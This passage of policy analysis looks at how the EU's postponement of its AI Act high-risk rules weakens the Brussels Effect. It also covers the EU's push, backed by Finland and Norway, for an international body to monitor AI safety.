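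The EU weakened its position when it postponed the high-risk rules. Governments elsewhere lost a working example to copy, and firms lost the deadline that had pushed them to prepare. The delay directly affected Norway, whose government opened a new consultation on 30 October 2026 to bring the EU's amendments into its draft (Teige 2026, *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*). A sceptic can reasonably infer that foreign governments have little reason to copy EU rules early if the EU postpones them when industry and Washington complain.

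American pressure was only one cause of the delay. The technical standards were late, and in July 2025 more than 40 European business leaders, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The EU also did not delay the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to American developers, and the Commission is now using them to question OpenAI and Anthropic.

The postponement therefore weakens the Brussels Effect mainly for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools and credit scoring. For frontier models, the AI Office's size is the bigger constraint, because developers won't take the rules more seriously abroad than they do in Europe.

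The Commission is also seeking an international agreement instead of relying on the market. Uuk reports that the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", and his government opposes international rules. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. According to Uuk, the EU now hopes for a better reception and is raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Such a body could show Kenya or Brazil the evidence behind a developer's safety claims, which trade does not. It would need the cooperation of the United States, where most of that evidence is.
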